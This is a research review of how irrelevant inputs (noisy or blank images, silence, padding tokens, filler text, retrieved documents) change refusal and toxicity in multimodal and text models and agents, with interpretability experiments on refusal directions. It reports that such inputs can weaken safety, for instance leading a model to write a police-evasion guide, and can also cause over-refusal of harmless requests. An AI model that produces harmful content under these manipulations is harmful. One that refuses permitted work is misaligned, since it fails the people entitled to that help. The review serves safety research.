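In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested whether visual noise adds to the effect of a picture. They paired 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic replies with a clean picture or a noisy copy of it. The share of toxic replies rose with noise in all three main models, from 34.8% to 44.1% in MiniGPT-4-13B, from 50.5% to 57.2% in InternVL2-8B and from 57.7% to 60.1% in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

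The rate also rose in four newer models at each of three noise levels. At the strongest level, it rose by 9 to 12 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Ivy-VL-3B, but by only 3 points in Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. The smallest increases could be due to chance, because the models sampled their replies at random and MiniGPT-4's result with the clean picture varied by about 1.6 points between runs. More noise did not always raise the rate further. MiniGPT-4's rate peaked at 46.3% and fell to 44.1% under stronger noise.

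This evidence concerns toxicity, which is related to refusal but not the same. A model can produce more toxic text because it declines less often or because the replies it was already giving become cruder. The experiment also had no condition without a picture and no harmless requests, so it cannot show a shift in the refusal threshold.

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove this sensitivity through training. Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, contains about 4,500 ordinary tasks and 2,000 safety examples, 500 of which pair a harmful instruction with a randomly chosen photograph. During training they added noise of varying strength to 70% of the pictures. The next table shows the percentage of toxic replies with the clean picture and then with the noisy one.

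| Model | No extra training | VLGuard | Robust-VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5 → 57.2 | 27.7 → 39.9 | 29.9 → 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7 → 60.1 | 50.3 → 52.3 | 43.6 → 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8 → 44.1 | 41.3 → 43.7 | 16.0 → 16.5 |

Robust-VLGuard reduced both toxicity and the effect of noise in all three models. In InternVL2-8B, ordinary VLGuard training lowered toxicity but nearly doubled the gap between clean and noisy pictures, from 6.7 to 12.2 points. A safety test with only clean pictures would have overstated that model's improvement. The two training sets differ in their examples as well as in the noise, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of noisy pictures from that of unrelated ones.

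### Damage to a picture that carries the request

Visual noise has a different effect when the model has to read the picture. Wang and colleagues found that noise lowered InternVL2-8B's score from 59.9 to 54.4 on MM-Vet, a test of questions about images. A model that misreads a noisy picture may also miss a harmful instruction in it, or refuse because it cannot read the picture.

Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, measured refusal by rendering harmful and harmless instructions as images and asking 18 models only to "Describe the image". They consider it acceptable to comply even when the text is harmful, provided the model adds a warning. They then altered the images in five ways: a photographic background, a noisy background, slight rotation, a smaller font and translation of the text into Chinese. They did not test cropping or resizing, although they name both as examples of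 mild changes.

Most alterations raised refusal of the harmful images by 5 to 12 percentage points. GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose from 70% to 82% with the noisy background. Refusals should have fallen if the noise had only hidden the harmful words. Ren and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 was trained on noisy attack images and became oversensitive to them, but they did not test this. The model may also have answered more evasively when it could not read the text well, and the judge would count those answers as refusals.

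The GPT-5 and Gemini models were steadier, with an average change below 5 points. Part of that stability may come from measuring change in percentage points. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the unaltered harmful images, so a shift as large as GPT-4.1's, measured in standard deviations, would have raised its rate to only about 6%.

### Silence and noise beside a written question

An audio model can be given a written question with a silent recording, much like an image model can be given one with a blank image. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave four open models 350 harmful questions as text, either alone or with 2 to 14 seconds of silence or one of two kinds of random noise. Each model answered every question five times, and a question counted as a successful attack if at least one answer was harmful.

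In Qwen-Audio, the added sound changed the attack success rate by up to 32.58 points. This must have been a rise, to about 52%, because text alone succeeded on 19.7% of the questions. Silence also affected the newer Qwen2-Audio, but even longer silences made little difference to the two versions of SALMONN, another open audio model. Random noise had a significant effect on all four models. Silence is therefore not a neutral input for every model, and it was not interchangeable with noise, as blank pictures were with noise pictures in the ten-model test.

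These results show that irrelevant sound can weaken safety, but they are a poor measure of refusal. When SALMONN received only text, its answers often counted as safe because they were irrelevant, not because it refused. An attack also counted as successful if any of five attempts produced a harmful answer, so the success rate rises if sound spreads the same number of harmful answers over more questions, even though the average answer is no more dangerous. The researchers did not score refusals of harmless questions, so the shift in the refusal threshold is unknown.

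*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken harmful requests and recordings altered to disrupt speech recognition. Neither is irrelevant sound in the sense used here.

A study of reasoning shows why it helps to measure changes in individual answers as well as the average. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave six audio models written mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions accompanied by silence, noise or everyday sounds. Besides accuracy, they counted how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With five seconds of silence, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on the mathematics questions stayed at 79.15%, but 10.2% of its answers changed between right and wrong, about half in each direction. An average refusal rate could hide changes in the same way.

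Adding any audio at all mattered more than which sound it was. Replacing silence with noise changed the correctness of 5.7% of the same model's answers, about half as many as adding silent audio did. Longer and louder sounds changed more answers. Telling the model to focus on the useful input did not consistently reduce the changes, but taking the majority of eight answers cut the changes under silence from 10.2% to 4.3%. The study did not test an equally trivial addition to the text, so some of the changes may come from a general sensitivity to altered prompts rather than from sound in particular.

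### Background sound that ought to change the answer

Background sound is sometimes relevant to whether a request is harmful. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings in which a spoken request sounds harmful by itself but becomes harmless once the listener hears the setting, such as an emergency response. Its 3,000 recordings combine 50 backgrounds with ten spoken requests each and vary the speaker's gender, emotion and speed. In a sample checked by people, majorities judged 92.0% of the requests harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it.

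In this test, a model should take the background into account. The 12 models tested still refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless recordings. Measuring how much the background changed their behaviour also requires the refusal rate for the speech alone. This rate can be calculated from the benchmark's combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the rate and the share of harmless recordings that the model does not refuse.

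| Model | Speech alone refused | Speech with background refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-Audio | 41.6% | 42.8% |

On average, GPT-Audio refused about as often with the background sound as without it. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio refused far less with it. This may reflect good use of the reassuring setting as context, or any background sound may make these models refuse less, as silence and noise may have done with Qwen2-Audio in the earlier test. The sound could also have masked some of the words, though human listeners found the speech almost perfectly clear.

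Combining each spoken request with background sound from an unrelated scene would distinguish between these explanations. If refusals fell just as far, the models would be reacting to the presence of sound rather than its meaning. Current audio models also need a similar test with written requests, both harmful and borderline harmless. Each request would be tested with no recording, silence, noise, everyday sounds and matched filler. Counting how often models switch from refusing to answering, and from answering to refusing, would then show whether sound moves the refusal threshold, as a blank image does in many vision-language models, or mainly makes refusals less predictable.

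## What do padding text and irrelevant documents do?

Most of the evidence about irrelevant text comes from text-only models, so it may not fully apply to multimodal models. The main exception comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave filler text to vision-language models. Experimenters can extend irrelevant text to hundreds of thousands of tokens and choose how close its topic is to that of the request, which they can't do with a blank picture.

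### Padding tokens that the model should ignore

"Padding" can mean filler text, which the model is supposed to read, or padding tokens, which it is supposed to ignore. Servers often process several requests together in a batch, and all the requests in a batch need the same length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. It also adds an attention mask, a list that marks which positions the model should skip. If the mask is correct, the padding tokens have no effect on the answer.

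Programmers sometimes get the mask wrong. In Hugging Face's widely used transformers library, leaving out the mask can cause the model to treat padding as real input. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this error in ten open text models by placing up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and marking them all as valid input.

Llama-3.1-8B still refused most of 200 harmful requests with fewer than 32 visible padding tokens. With 128, far fewer tokens than a typical blank image adds, the attack success rate reached 77.5%. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model classified the answer as harmful, so the rise reflects a real loss of safety.

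Llama-2-7B broke down in a different way. When asked whether it was human, it returned an empty answer with eight padding tokens and meaningless strings of words and symbols with 16 or more. The two Gemma models kept answering well at every padding length. Himelstein and colleagues report attack success only for Llama-3.1-8B and only on harmful requests, so their results do not show whether its refusal threshold moved or it lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

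Visible padding tokens are an extreme case of irrelevant input. A model sees ordinary words and image tokens many times in training, but training normally masks padding, so the model has no chance to learn that it means nothing. The result is therefore more relevant to software errors that leave padding visible than to filler. Such an error could still distort an experiment on irrelevant inputs, for example if short text-only prompts were padded to match much longer prompts with images in the same batch.

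### Filler of up to a few thousand tokens

Neutral filler text had milder effects on vision-language models and more often made them stricter than looser. In the first run by Zhang and colleagues, a repeated neutral passage before the request moved the threshold by at least 0.2 in 12 of the 22 settings. Ten of these became stricter, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off (+0.63). The two that became looser were MiMo-VL-7B-RL and InternVL3.5-8B, both with reasoning off. Every setting used the same passage, so a different one might have produced a different balance of stricter and looser results.

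The amount of filler mattered little at these lengths. The second run tested 17 settings at several filler lengths, with the longest between four and sixteen times the shortest. In 14 of them, the threshold shift differed by less than 0.2 between the shortest and longest filler. For example, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's threshold shifted by +0.27 with 270 tokens of filler and by +0.20 with 4,160.

The image inputs in these experiments were no longer than the filler, and both were short compared with the contexts that current models accept. The results therefore do not show how a multimodal model behaves after a long input, such as a hundred pages of scanned documents.

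### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Much longer contexts are common for agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four text-based agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark that offers imitation tools such as a search engine and a social media account. AgentHarm contains 44 harmful tasks in areas such as fraud and disinformation, each in four versions, and comparable benign tasks. The researchers used the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that failures would more likely come from the padding than from the task's difficulty.

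The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, with a lower maximum for models that could not accept that many. It consisted of random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopedia articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It came either before or after the task description. The main results on refusal come from tests with random tokens placed after the task description.

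| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The paper's abstract and results section both report that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell, but they differ on how far. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes it as half the initial rate, which would be about 40%.

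These refusals may not be safety decisions. GPT-4.1-nano also became much worse at benign tasks over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused its additional refusals. A model that can no longer find the task among 200,000 random tokens may reply that it cannot help, and a judge may label that reply a refusal. Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell, but with 200,000 tokens it could not complete even benign tasks, so fewer refusals did not make it more able to help with harmful ones.

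Some details suggest that the harmfulness of the task still affected GPT-4.1-nano's behaviour. Its refusals began to rise at shorter lengths for tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities than for other categories. Its scores also fell further on harmful tasks, to about a third of their initial level, compared with half on benign tasks. If padding halved the score on every task the model attempted, and the additional refusals affected only harmful tasks, the share of harmful tasks attempted would fall from 95% to 60% and the harmful score would fall to about 32% of its initial level, close to the observed third. This calculation is rough, because agents can earn partial credit before refusing, and the rise in refusals from 5% to 40% is only about 15 of the 44 tasks.

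More padding did not always mean more refusals. With 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than with 200,000, although its performance continued to decline.

The kind and position of the padding affected how well the agents performed. GPT-4.1-nano scored best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task, probably because the task description was then close to the point where the model begins to answer. These comparisons used task scores, so they do not show which kind of padding changes refusal most.

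Some agents refused only after they had called at least one tool. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share was larger in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses at the last step may already have gathered the information it needed for a harmful task.

### Longer instructions or remembered tasks?

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that compared added length with added content. The agents stored notes on how they completed earlier tasks and retrieved up to three of them for each new task. The earlier tasks were all harmless. The control condition replaced the notes with extra descriptive detail in the agent's standing instructions, keeping the prompt equally long.

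The next table gives attack success rates in percent for three of the five models. BrowserART tests models on harmful web tasks, and SafeAgentBench tests them on dangerous household instructions.

| Test and model | No notes | Notes on harmless tasks | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART, GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| BrowserART, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| BrowserART, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
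| SafeAgentBench, GPT-4o | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| SafeAgentBench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| SafeAgentBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |

Across all five models and both tests, the notes raised attack success by between 2.6 and 16 percentage points, while the longer instructions changed it by at most 3.3 points in either direction. Length alone therefore explains little of the effect, at least for additions as short as three notes. The control does not show what 100,000 tokens would do, and its extra text was instructions, which are not irrelevant in the way that fiction or random tokens are.

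Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved notes that described a procedure, such as opening something and then placing an object inside. The procedures were harmless, but every note was an example of carrying out a task rather than declining one. When the memory also contained refusals of harmful tasks, the agents acted unsafely less often but refused more harmless tasks. This looks more like a lower threshold for refusing than a better ability to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones.

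### Safe documents can produce unsafe answers

Retrieval-augmented generation also adds harmless material to a prompt, usually to make answers more accurate. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 text models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieved documents. A keyword search picked the five best-matching passages from about 20 million in the English Wikipedia, and the prompt told the model to answer only from those passages. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled the answers.

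Eight of the 11 models gave far more unsafe answers when they were given documents. For Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Only 5.3% of the document sets contained a harmful answer to the question, so dangerous passages found by the search seem unlikely to explain all of the increase. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for six models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
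|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Unsafe documents made an unsafe answer much more likely, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe ones.

An and colleagues may have missed some harmful passages, because they counted a set of documents as unsafe only if two judge models agreed, and then removed false alarms by hand. Missed passages are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because about a quarter of the sets labelled "safe" would have to contain harmful answers to account for Llama-3-8B's rise from 0.3% to 7.9%.

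One of their examples shows how a safe document can contribute to an unsafe answer. Llama-3-8B refused a request for a guide to evading the police in a high-speed chase. The search then supplied passages on the history of car chases, a legal debate about police shootings, a fugitive bank robber and the speed of Spitfire aircraft. With these in the prompt, the model wrote the guide. Most of its advice did not appear in any of the passages, but one nonsensical tip for escaping came from a description of the GPS trackers that police attach to fleeing cars.

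An and colleagues suspect that relevant passages make a topic appear acceptable, and that being asked to summarise sources moves the model outside the situations its safety training covered. Once it starts to answer, it fills the gaps from its own knowledge. Telling models that they could also use their own knowledge barely changed the share of unsafe answers. But both versions of the prompt asked the model to use the documents, so the experiment does not show what the same passages would do without that instruction.

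A single passage was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more passages generally increased the number of unsafe answers. This increase cannot be attributed to length alone, because each added passage was also on roughly the same subject as the harmful question. Most of these documents are therefore not strictly task-irrelevant, since they are on the question's topic even though they do not contain the answer.

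### Documents on the topic and off it

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open text models on the same 346 harmful questions under four conditions, to separate the effect of the documents' topic from that of their length. The models received no documents, a set of documents that included the answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, or randomly chosen harmless articles on subjects such as arboretums and climate change's effects on birds. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

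All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer, and least often when the documents were random articles. The random articles also made the context longer but did not make the models less safe, which suggests that a longer context alone is not enough to weaken safety.

On-topic documents that didn't contain the answer had mixed effects. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B gave about as many unsafe answers as with no documents, or fewer. Phi-4-14B gave slightly more, though still few, and Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more. In one case, Qwen-2.5-7B refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it noted that they lacked the information but described the steps anyway. With random articles, it only noted that the information was missing.

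Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a similar result with agents that fetch a web page before answering. They scored responses to 320 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The off-topic pages covered sensitive subjects unrelated to the requests, namely malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a weakness in the Linux operating system. The table gives the average score for four of the eight models and for all eight together.

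| Model | No page | On-topic page | Off-topic page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.45 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 3.07 | 1.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.46 | 1.36 |
| All eight models | 1.80 | 2.66 | 1.72 |

On average, adding an off-topic page changed harmfulness little, but two Qwen models became more harmful and Gemma-3-12B became much less harmful. The average for the other seven models, leaving out Gemma, is the same with or without an off-topic page. Irrelevant web pages, like blank images, can apparently make some models more harmful and others less harmful.

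On-topic pages raised harmfulness even when they argued against the requested behaviour. For example, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it had fetched a page of evacuation instructions for fire wardens. Across the eight models, opposing pages raised the average harmfulness score by 0.45 when they were on-topic and lowered it by 0.10 when they were not. Masking the topic-specific words restored refusal, even though the page still argued against the behaviour. Among commercial models, on-topic opposing pages raised the score by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

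The two studies have consistent results for the three models they share. In the web-page experiment, on-topic opposing pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but had no statistically reliable effect on Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-3-12B. Qwen was also the exception in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. A model's sensitivity to on-topic text therefore seems fairly stable, at least across these two tests.

On-topic documents weakened most of the models tested by An and colleagues but only one or two of the five in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and the reason for this difference is less clear. The kind of question may partly explain it. The questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* require particular facts from particular Wikipedia articles, which a model may be unable to supply without the article. A request to write a guide or a speech is easier to fulfil from general knowledge. This explanation remains untested because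 the models also differ between the two studies.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models access to Wikipedia or the open web and found that refusals fell. On one set of harmful requests, access to Wikipedia lowered refusal from 96% to 68% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 96% to 85% in GPT-4o-mini. The researchers conclude that the fall is largely independent of the retrieved content, which seems to contradict the importance of topic. However, they varied only the source, depth and accuracy of the search, and did not replace the results with unrelated pages. The agents wrote their own search queries from the harmful requests, so most of what they retrieved was probably on topic. The findings support the narrower claim that better retrieval does not restore safety.

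Documents can also make a model too strict. The benchmark in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) pairs harmless questions with document sets that include harmful passages, and shows that models sometimes refuse to answer. Harmful passages give the model some reason for caution, unlike harmless text on an unrelated topic.

### Unable or unwilling?

Random documents made the models safest partly because they led to more refusals on the grounds that information was missing. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated these refusals from those made for safety reasons. Refusals over missing information generally became more common with on-topic documents and even more common with random ones.

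In one example, Phi-4 gave harmless replies both with and without documents, but it rejected the request for its content only when there were no documents. It was asked what method a text called *Harassment Architecture* describes for causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request," and called the subject inappropriate and unsafe. With random articles about gardening, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I don't have any information," and explained that the documents did not mention the text.

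*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories and makes the same distinction between what a model cannot do and what it should not do. A refusal based on inability lasts only while the model lacks the information. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.3% of the harmful questions correctly with random documents and 41.3% when the documents contained the answer. For Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 0.9% and 90.7%. These figures measure accuracy, and some accurate answers were not harmful, but they show that the low rate with random documents is weak evidence about whether a model is willing to answer.

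If models refuse because they are unable to answer, they should refuse harmless questions too, and a test by An and colleagues suggests that they do. Models were given harmless factual questions and told to answer only from five documents. Llama-3-8B answered 65.2% of the questions correctly when the documents contained the answer, and 0.3% when the documents were random. GPT-4o fell from 70.8% to 2.9%. Some of the lost answers may have been wrong answers rather than refusals, but random documents clearly interfere with answers to harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

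A weak model can look safe because it is unable to do the task. In An and colleagues' main test, Gemma-7B was one of the few models that documents did not make less safe. But it also refused 22.2% of the harmless questions even though the documents contained the answers, and it often wrongly responded that the documents contained nothing relevant.

There are therefore two likely reasons why safe documents can weaken refusal while random documents produce the safest answers. Documents on the topic can lead some models to draw on harmful knowledge they already have, and random documents do this much less. Random documents also lead models to report that the answer is missing, especially when the prompt asks for an answer based on the documents. The web-page experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because its prompts asked the agent to respond "based on the content" of the page. An off-topic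 page could make a model less likely to refuse because it is unwilling, but more likely to refuse because it can't find the answer, and the average score would barely change.

Images can cause the same confusion. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines questions that the accompanying image cannot answer, and it labels refusals due to missing evidence separately from other refusals. It also records whether a response uses refusal language but still tries to answer, as Qwen-2.5-7B's response about the chemical agent did. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used did not record why a model refused, so some of the additional refusals with a blank image could also be reports of missing information.

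## Where inside the model does an irrelevant image act?

A blank image may change how a model understands a request, or only whether it then refuses. Refusal rates cannot distinguish between the two, so researchers measure the model's hidden states and alter them to see whether the answers change. These methods come from work on text models.

### How text models arrive at a refusal

Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in text models depends largely on one direction in the hidden state. To find such a direction, researchers record the hidden state at one layer and one position for many harmful and many harmless requests. They then average each group and subtract:

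*r = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference*

The further a request's hidden state lies along the direction *r*, the more likely the model is to refuse. Arditi and colleagues also showed that changing the hidden state along this direction changes whether the model refuses, so the link is causal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reviews later studies, some of which found several independent safety directions rather than one, while others found that adding a fixed direction does not work reliably on new inputs.

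A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or refuse a request that it doesn't represent as harmful. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* tested this by comparing hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes the closing template tokens. When the model answered harmful requests, their hidden states at the last token of the request were close to those of other harmful requests, but at the last token of the input they were close to those of harmless requests that the model answered. The hidden state at the end of the request therefore reflects how harmful the request is, and the one at the end of the input reflects whether the model will refuse or answer.

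Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden state made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

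This test has a weakness, because "No" is also a typical refusal word. When a reader raised this in the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an author replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. A strong refusal signal is therefore evidence that the model will begin with a refusal, but not that it represents the request as harmful.

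Leong and colleagues measured where six text models get the information they use to decide whether to refuse a request. When a request was harmful, the last position attended more to the closing template tokens and less to the words of the request. The researchers then replaced the information that the last position reads from the template tokens with information from a harmless request of the same length. This greatly raised the models' estimated tendency to comply, even when they changed only a few attention heads, the parallel units that read from other positions. The same replacement at the words of the request had much less effect in most of the models. The researchers estimated compliance from the final hidden state, not from complete answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found a clear safety signal at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, in models from the Llama,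 Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families.

### An image after the request

Zhang and colleagues used four tests to check whether a blank image acts at this last stage. One test, which needs no access to the model's internals, uses the 19 of their 22 settings in which the image came after the request. In that position, the image cannot alter the hidden states at the request's tokens, yet the refusal threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19. A blank image can therefore change refusal without changing how the model encodes the words of the request.

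If vision-language models resemble text models, the harmfulness signal at the last token of the request also stays the same. That would help explain why the image usually moves the threshold more than the separation between harmful and harmless requests. This is an inference, because the model could assess harm again at later positions, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about the model's judgement of harm.

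The image's position also makes it unclear how the image affects the answer. The effect could come from later tokens attending to the image, or from the image pushing those tokens further from the start of the input, since models encode token positions.

### Blocking attention to the image

To test whether the image's effect depends on later tokens attending to it, Zhang and colleagues blocked that attention at every layer. The image tokens stayed in the input, so the input's length and the other tokens' positions did not change. A judge model labelled the complete answers.

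The table shows refusal rates in percent. The tests of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct used 100 harmless requests each. The other tests used 659 harmless and 655 harmful requests. MiMo-VL ran with its reasoning mode off.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
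| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

In four of the five models, the block clearly moved refusal back towards its text-only level. In the two LLaVA checkpoints released with VLGuard, it removed about 60% of the shift (Clean) and a little over half (Mixed), as measured by the threshold formula. The block worked both in models that the image had made stricter and in models that the image had made less strict, so it does not simply raise or lower refusal.

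The individual answers from Qwen3-VL-8B support this. The image had made the model refuse 37 requests that it answered when given only the text, and the block reversed 27 of those refusals. The block reversed only three of the 45 refusals that occurred both with and without the image. In Kimi-VL, the block reversed 13 of the 18 refusals the image had caused, but Zhang and colleagues did not count the overall change because it was not clear enough with only 100 requests.

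The researchers also blocked attention in one quarter of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers at a time. Refusals fell by 10, 10 and 15 points when they blocked the first, second and third quarters, and did not clearly change when they blocked the last. The model therefore takes in information from the image gradually, finishing by about layer 27.

The block did not return every model exactly to its text-only level. MiMo-VL ended about 10 points above it on harmless requests, and Qwen3-VL-8B ended 9 points above. The block covered every later position, so the content of the image could no longer reach the answer. The remaining difference must come from the shifted positions of the later tokens or from a side effect of the block, and the experiment had no control to separate these. A text-only prompt with a gap in its position numbers would measure the effect of position alone.

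The shift that remained after the block is harder to explain in the LLaVA checkpoints, where the image came before the request. The threshold was still shifted by about −0.33 in the Clean checkpoint and +0.21 in the Mixed one. Matched filler moves the request by the same number of positions but shifted the thresholds by only −0.09 and +0.08, so position alone probably doesn't explain the remaining shift, unless the filler's content happened to cancel the effect of position. Because the image came before the request, the test also cannot show whether the image changes how LLaVA processes the request or only the decision at the end.

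Filler tokens inserted in the same place as the image reduced MiMo-VL's refusals about as much as the image did, so any inserted tokens may have this effect, not only an image.

### The refusal signal before the answer starts

An irrelevant image could affect whether the model decides to refuse before it starts answering, or it could change the answer as the model writes it. To tell which happens, Zhang and colleagues measured the refusal signal, how far the hidden state at the last input token lies along the refusal direction. They computed this direction separately for each model, using the method developed for text models. With text alone, a refused request had a higher signal than an answered one about 93% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, 94% in Kimi-VL and 84% in MiMo-VL.

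They then estimated from the text-only requests how the chance of refusal depends on the signal, and used that relation to predict refusal from the signals measured with the image. If the image acts through the signal, the predicted change in refusal should match the observed change. The table shows both changes in percentage points for the harmless requests.

| Model | Observed change | Predicted from the signal |
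|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, image before the request | +29.6 | +24.7 |
| LLaVA Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the Clean checkpoint and MiMo-VL, the signal had moved in the same direction as the refusal rate before the model began its response. In MiMo-VL, only the direction matches. The predicted fall of 51 percentage points is larger than the model's text-only refusal rate of about 44%, so the relation estimated from text cannot hold for its inputs with images.

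The signal did not change in Kimi-VL or the Mixed checkpoint, although refusals rose by 15 to 19 points. In Kimi-VL, the signal predicted text-only refusals very well, so a poor signal does not explain the result. The image may change refusal there along another direction, or only after the answer has begun. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found similar differences between models when a safety instruction led them to decline questions about pictures. Answered and declined questions separated clearly along the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL and moderately in LLaVA-1.6, but largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision.

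A signal can correlate with refusal without causing it. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, gave spoken requests to Qwen2.5-Omni and found a direction at layer 8 that separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Removing that direction hardly changed the model's tendency to begin with a refusal, with about one seventieth of the effect of removing the corresponding direction at layer 16. Information can be easy to read at a layer without the model depending on it there, so showing that a signal causes refusal requires changing the hidden state.

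### Adding and removing the image's effect

Zhang and colleagues measured how much, on average, a blank image changes Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden state at the last input token in layer 18, halfway through the model. They added this difference to the hidden state for text-only requests and subtracted it for requests with the image. As a control, they did the same with a random vector of equal length.

| Condition | Refused, out of 100 harmless requests |
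|---|---|
| Text only | 44 |
| Text only, image's difference added | 65 |
| Text only, random direction added | 39 |
| Blank image | 81 |
| Blank image, image's difference removed | 64 |
| Blank image, random direction removed | 79 |

The image caused 37 extra refusals. Adding the difference reproduced 21 of them, and removing it undid 17. Neither random direction had a clear effect, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result.

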